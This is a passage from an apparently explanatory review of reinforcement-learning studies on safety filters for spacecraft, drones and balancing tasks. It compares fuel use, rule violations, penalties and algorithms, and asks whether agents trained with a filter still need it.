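Dunlap and colleagues trained ten agents with the filter and ten without, each for 5 million steps, and then tested every agent on the same 100 cases. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

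| Measure | Trained and flown without filter | Trained and flown with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected weight (maximum 1) | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Return | 2.15 | 2.02 |
| Episode length | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Fuel use, as total change in speed | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Torque | 0.019 Nm | 0.061 Nm |

Both groups learned the task, but the filtered agents used 46 per cent more fuel and took nearly four minutes longer. The extra fuel accounts for most of their lower return. The reward deducts 0.02 for each metre per second, so the extra 5 m/s lowered the return by 0.10, out of a total difference of 0.125.

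Dunlap and colleagues attribute the extra fuel to the control needed to avoid unsafe states. That may be part of it, but the unfiltered agents followed every rule on more than 95 per cent of their steps while using a third less fuel. The filter may also waste fuel by holding its corrections for up to 10 seconds. The missing penalty may add to the waste, since an agent has little incentive to stop commanding excessive thrusts that have no effect. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

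The unfiltered inspection agents broke the speed limit on about 4 per cent of steps, compared with 37 to 51 per cent for docking agents trained in two dimensions with neither filter nor penalty. The limit is looser for inspection, but the incentive to speed also differs. A docking agent can nearly double its discounted reward by speeding, whereas an inspection agent that speeds still has to wait for the Sun and loses reward for the fuel it uses. This fits Hamilton's view that the filter most affects what an agent learns when the safety rule conflicts with the goal.

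The violation figures imply that, on some test flights with the filter on, the deputy strayed more than 600 m from the chief after starting within 100 m of it. Almost every violation was of the 5 m/s limit along one axis. The deputy hardly ever broke the distance-dependent limit, which does not allow 5 m/s until the deputy is about 620 m from the chief. The filter kept it inside the 800 m boundary, but those flights were not successful inspections at that point, and the interquartile mean would barely reflect them because it discards the worst quarter of results.

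### The missing test without the filter

Dunlap and colleagues tested agents trained with the filter only with it on, and agents trained without it only with it off, both during training and at the end. The fall in violations from 4.7 to 0.2 per cent therefore reflects the filter's effect during the test. The study can't show whether the agents learned the rules or came to rely on the filter.

The same design affects the comparison of learning speed. At the start of training, agents with a filter inspected almost all the points, while those without one inspected very few. Dunlap and colleagues explain that the filter stops the deputy from crashing, leaving the area or running out of power, so episodes last longer. The rule about the Sun also helps, because a sensor that faces the Sun cannot see any lit points. They conclude that agents needed less training with the filter.

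An agent has learned almost nothing at the start of training, though, so its high score must come mostly from the filter. In docking, too, every working filter raised the success rate of agents that had never trained with one. To measure how much faster the inspection agents learned, the researchers would have needed to test both groups the same way at each stage of training. The two groups finished with about the same inspected weight.

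### Drones trained to fly with and without a filter

The quadrotor study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew its agents with the filter on and with it off. PPO agents trained with the filter and a small penalty on corrections could barely follow their figure-of-eight path once the filter was off. Those trained with a larger penalty followed it as well as they had with the filter on. Comparing these agents with the study's agents trained without the filter shows how much of the drop in performance came from training with it.

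The filter is a model predictive safety filter. At each step, it uses a model of the drone to plan 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. It looks for the smallest change to the agent's command that allows a safe plan, one that ends in a set of states where a simple controller can keep the drone safe. It therefore combines the small corrections of an ASIF with the forward simulation of an implicit filter.

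The rules conflict with the task much more than they do in docking. The path extends 2 m from its centre along its longest axis, and the drone has to fly it in 5 seconds. If the drone swings smoothly out and back once along that axis, perfect tracking requires a top speed of about 2.5 m/s, but the rules allow only 2 m/s. The ends of the path also lie outside the permitted space. By simple arithmetic, a drone tracking the path perfectly would break one of these two rules about 60 per cent of the time.

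The table compares agents trained without the filter, which were penalized for each violation, to agents trained with the filter, which were penalized for its corrections. The return excludes these penalties and has a maximum of 250. The last column gives the share of training steps on which the agents broke a rule.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
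| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208 | 229 | 78.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199 | 207 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |

With the filter off, agents trained without it scored at least 207. Agents trained with it scored 31 at a weight of 1 and 11 at a weight of 0.1. These gaps are several times the standard deviations. A drone tracking perfectly would earn 11 in about a fifth of a second. Reliance on the filter can be isolated by comparing agents trained with and without it when both fly without it. By this test, the drones trained with a small penalty clearly relied on the filter. In the same test for docking, unpenalised PPO agents showed no clear reliance.

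The difference may come from what the filter had to do. A spacecraft whose thrusters stop keeps drifting at nearly the same speed, so the docking filter only had to limit that speed. A quadrotor falls or tips over unless its controller constantly balances four rotors, so a filter that keeps it within its permitted tilt and position also helps keep it flying. An agent trained with that filter can leave part of the job to it. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers did not record which commands the filter changed. The filtered and unfiltered agents also started each episode in different places, but that is unlikely to explain such a large collapse.

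Switching the filter on also lowered the unfiltered drone agents' return by 8 to 22 points, whereas in docking it usually helped untrained agents reach the chief. Slowing down brings a deputy closer to docking speed but makes a drone fall behind its path.

Penalties worked less well for the drones than for the docking agents. Docking agents with a penalty and no filter broke the speed limit about once per episode by the end of training. The unfiltered drones broke a rule on at least two thirds of their training steps whatever the penalty, and they still broke rules in the final tests without a filter. The drone penalties may have been too small to outweigh the task reward. In docking, the penalty for one step over the speed limit was at least 20 times the approach reward for a step at 0.4 m/s, but the largest drone penalty, 1, equaled the highest reward for one step. Pizarro Bejarano and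 colleagues could not use a larger penalty because the unfiltered agents failed to converge when it exceeded 1.

### How much faster the drones learned

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues credit the filter with large gains in sample efficiency, which the docking study found only in some comparisons. They trained agents with every combination of three changes: filtering the agent's commands, penalising corrections, and starting episodes only in states where the filter could find a safe plan.

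Agents with both filtered commands and safe starts reached 80 per cent of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed, and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. The group with all three changes had the best return and the fewest violations in training.

The safe starts seem to have caused much of this. According to the study, they significantly improved convergence and the final return, while filtering the commands cut violations to almost nothing. Docking agents could not gain from safe starts, since every docking episode begins with the deputy at rest, well within the speed limit. This may be one reason the filter sped up learning less in docking.

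Hamilton and colleagues criticised earlier studies for giving the safe method easier starting positions. The filtered drones with safe starts had this advantage in training, but every agent flew the final tests from the same 100 starting states. Hamilton and colleagues also criticised studies that let an episode continue after an event no real vehicle would survive. The drone episodes continued after a violation, but this helped the unfiltered agents, which would not converge if a violation ended the episode.

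Training in fewer steps does not necessarily take less time. In simulation, a training step with all three changes took about five times as long as an ordinary one, because the filter had to plan ahead at every step. At that rate, the filtered agents would still reach 80 per cent of the final return in about half the time ordinary training takes, but they would take about twice as long to reach a return of 200. The explicit docking filters need much less computation, so slower steps would cancel less of any gain from training in fewer steps.

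The researchers also trained agents in a more detailed simulation and flew them on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, with the filter on in every flight. Agents trained with the filter scored 306 to 316 out of 375, agents trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 312, and agents trained with neither scored 264. Training with the filter was therefore much better than training with neither and about as good as training with the penalty. The docking results were similar, with the penalty accounting for most of the improvement.

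The filter's guarantee also weakened in this experiment. In training, the filtered agents broke the rules on 2.7 to 11.9 per cent of steps, compared with 0.2 per cent in the simpler simulation. The training simulation included random noise and changing dynamics, and the filter could relax its rules so that it always had a command to return. It also allowed for less model error than the largest the researchers had measured, because their measurements included a significant number of outliers.

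### Penalties and corrected actions across five algorithms

Krasowski and colleagues tested filters with more algorithms but on simpler balancing tasks, using an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a point. They trained agents with TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, with ten random seeds each. DQN, which is off-policy, and one of the PPO versions choose from a fixed list of commands.

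Their filters fall into three groups. Action replacement replaces an unsafe command with a random safe one or with a backup controller's command, as a simplex filter does. Action projection picks the safe command nearest to the agent's, as an ASIF does. Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe commands.

On the quadrotor, penalizing each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, both with replacement and with projection. Averaged over the five algorithms, these agents outperformed the unfiltered ones. This agrees with the docking study, where the filter with a penalty was among the best configurations. But the benchmark's unfiltered agents had no penalty for violations, so it can't show whether adding a filter improves on a penalty alone. In the docking study, filters gained little in that comparison.

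Replacement also outperformed projection and masking on average, and its agents triggered the filter less often. In docking, explicit simplex also did better than ASIF, possibly because ASIF stepped in earlier. Earlier intervention cannot explain replacement's advantage, because all three methods used the same safe set. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection puts the vehicle at the edge of what is safe, where few safe commands remain for the next step, and a few unsafe commands in a row can leave the agent with almost no choice. Replacement's random safe command is more likely to move the vehicle away from the edge, and it gives the agent more varied experience. A docking simplex filter that holds the deputy exactly at the speed limit also keeps it at the edge of what is safe, so simplex and replacement may have done better for different reasons.

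The results agree most strongly on corrected actions. On the pendulum, PPO agents that trained on the projected command instead of their own averaged a reward of −1.14 in the final tests, and the filter was still changing their commands on about three quarters of steps. The other PPO configurations with continuous commands averaged between −0.06 and −0.13. TD3, SAC and DQN agents trained on projected commands did as well as any others. Krasowski and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result to the fact that this training breaks its assumption that the data come from its current policy.

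This supports the explanation that the docking agents failed because of the broken assumption rather than too little exploration. The PPO agents that chose actions from a fixed list also did badly on corrected actions, with an average reward of −0.52, although they could not drift to ever larger commands as the docking agents apparently did. The drift may therefore have made the docking failure worse, but it was not necessary for a failure.

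Storing two records for each intervention, one with the safe command and one with the agent's own command and a penalty, fixed the PPO agents' training on the pendulum, where they reached an average reward of −0.07. The second record presumably supplies the information that the corrected action leaves out. On the quadrotor, storing both records lowered performance when the filter used replacement, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and training on corrected actions only with off-policy algorithms.

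In the final pendulum results, the filter intervened on a share of steps that rounds to zero for most configurations, with or without a penalty. If the filter never changes an agent's commands, removing it makes no difference, so these agents could run without it from the starting positions in the test. Hamilton and colleagues found the same on their pendulum.

Krasowski and colleagues report that filtered agents performed better than unfiltered ones at the start of training and converged about as fast or faster. They caution that unfiltered agents may sometimes learn more about how the vehicle behaves, because they see what happens after an unsafe command.

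### Off-policy learning behind a filter

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that on-policy algorithms benefit more from a filter than off-policy ones, but their off-policy SAC agents rarely docked. Two other studies with working off-policy agents do not support this conclusion.

Oh and colleagues, whose theorem covers agents that keep a permissive filter after training, tested it with SAC on two simulated driving tasks, Circle and Goal. SAC converged with and without the filter. It converged faster with the filter, and the speedup was larger on Circle than on Goal. They attribute the speedup to the filter preventing unsafe exploration and leave measuring the effect on learning speed to future work. On Goal, the filtered agents also had much higher returns than agents trained with constrained policy optimization, which limits expected violations without a filter.

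SAC succeeded here, so the docking study's poor SAC results are more likely due to its SAC settings than to the filter. Oh and colleagues did not run PPO, so their results don't show whether SAC gains more than PPO.

The other study compared algorithms with the same safety filter, and PPO did far worse. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose each command and how long to hold it. An agent that can safely hold its commands for longer needs less sensing, computing and communication. The tasks were to keep a pendulum, a cart with a pole on it, or a quadrotor near its balance point.

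Before each command, the filter predicts the next state with a simplified model. If the predicted state crosses a threshold, it substitutes a backup controller's command and shortens the holding time to the minimum. This makes it a simplex filter that looks one step ahead. On the pendulum, the best PPO agent held its commands for about 0.09 seconds on average. The best DQN agents averaged 0.397 seconds, and SAC averaged 0.379 seconds. In some PPO runs the agent repeatedly triggered the filter, and in others it settled on the shortest holding time.

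Haroon and colleagues think the penalties explain this. The reward deducts 100 for each intervention and 1,000 if the vehicle breaks a hard limit, and such events are rare. An off-policy algorithm can learn from them many times, while PPO soon discards them. The docking study's reasoning favored PPO, on the grounds that SAC has trouble learning when the filter will step in. That argument applies mainly to training without a penalty, and Haroon and colleagues used a very large one. Which algorithm works better with a filter may therefore depend on the size of the intervention penalty.

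### Removing the filter and its penalty together

Haroon and colleagues also trained DQN agents without the filter and conclude from the comparison that the filter is essential. The table gives the average holding time in seconds over three random seeds, where longer is better.

| Task | With filter and penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 | 0.167 |
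| Quadrotor in a plane | 0.281 | 0.222 |

The agents without the filter also strayed further from the balance point. But the experiment switched off both the filter's override and the penalty for triggering it, so it cannot show which of the two mattered. Hamilton and colleagues varied them separately in docking and found that the penalty explained most of the difference in success and nearly all the difference in speeding, but that may not hold here.

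Another group of agents comes closer to separating the two. These agents had no override, and the algorithm penalized them whenever the filter's test would have rejected their command. It raised the penalty if the agent broke the rule too often and lowered it otherwise, an approach called Lagrangian relaxation. On the three tasks, their holding times were 21 to 52 per cent shorter than those of the filtered agents. They broke hard limits at a rate of up to 35 per cent, even when the researchers picked the best version of each agent from its training run.

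The agents with an adjustable penalty and no filter therefore did worse than the filtered agents, which had a fixed penalty of 100. This comparison also changes two things at once, the filter and the type of penalty, so its apparent contradiction of the docking finding that a penalty alone is nearly as good may not be real. An adjustable penalty can be unstable. At the end of training on the pendulum, the violation rate with this penalty averaged 43 per cent with a standard deviation of 49. If that spread is across three seeds, one agent must have broken the limit at a rate of about 96 per cent or more, and the other two at no more than about 35 per cent. The experiment lacked a group with a fixed penalty of 100 and no override, like the docking agents that trained with a violation penalty and no filter.

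On the hardest task, controlling a quadrotor in three dimensions, removing the filter made less difference. SAC agents without the filter or its penalty held their commands for about 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.302 seconds for filtered agents, but tilted about twice as much. SAC agents with the adjustable penalty did as well as the filtered ones and broke no hard limits. The claim that the filter is essential therefore holds for DQN agents on the three simpler tasks, but not clearly for SAC agents on the quadrotor task.

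### Training agents that no longer need the filter

The three-dimensional quadrotor is also a rare case in which agents trained with a filter apparently stopped needing it. Haroon and colleagues report that the filter never intervened in tests of the selected SAC agent, even when they changed the drone's mass by 30 per cent or applied disturbances.

The filter could not have protected the drone much there anyway. Its backup controller holds each command for at least 0.04 seconds, which is too long for this drone, and the calculated errors can grow by 19 per cent with every step under the backup. The researchers kept this flaw on purpose, to see whether the training signal alone would produce a safe policy. The filter served mainly as a warning to the agent, which lost 100 points whenever it triggered the filter and another 1,000 if the weak backup then let the drone break a hard limit.

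The penalty for an intervention is much larger relative to the reward in this experiment than in docking. An agent can earn at most 2 per step, plus a bonus of up to 48 for long holding times in the version with the best result. The penalty is at least twice the highest reward for a step. In docking, it was about a fifth of the reward for a step flown at 0.4 m/s.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give a general argument for combining a filter with a penalty. A command that triggers the filter has the same effect as the corrected command but incurs a penalty, so an optimal agent would always choose the corrected command itself and would be safe without the filter. They add that this is not guaranteed in practice and that the weight of the penalty affects what the agent learns.

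The argument is sound for a perfect agent, but it applies to any penalty above zero, so it cannot explain why the penalty's size matters. An agent that picks its commands partly at random can't match the corrected command exactly. To avoid the penalty, it has to keep some distance from the limit, which loses it a little task reward. If the penalty is smaller than that loss, the agent gets more reward by pushing against the filter. This is why the drones with small weights depended on the filter and those with larger ones could fly without it, at least for tracking the path.

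Researchers have tried other ways to reach the same goal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues classify an earlier AFRL docking paper and a study of diesel engine emissions as attempts to phase out the filter during training. Wagener and colleagues end the learning episode at the first intervention, and the 2026 work on distilling safety filters trains the policy to copy filtered commands. These methods discourage interventions to different degrees, but each gives the agent information it would not get from a silent filter.

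Even the better results apply only to the conditions tested. Without the filter, the drones with the largest correction penalties tracked their path but still broke the rules. The three-dimensional quadrotor broke none, but it only had to hover, so performing well and staying safe required the same behaviour. The drone task is the most like docking in that it rewards the agent for breaking a rule, and no penalty the researchers tried made it safe to remove the filter there.
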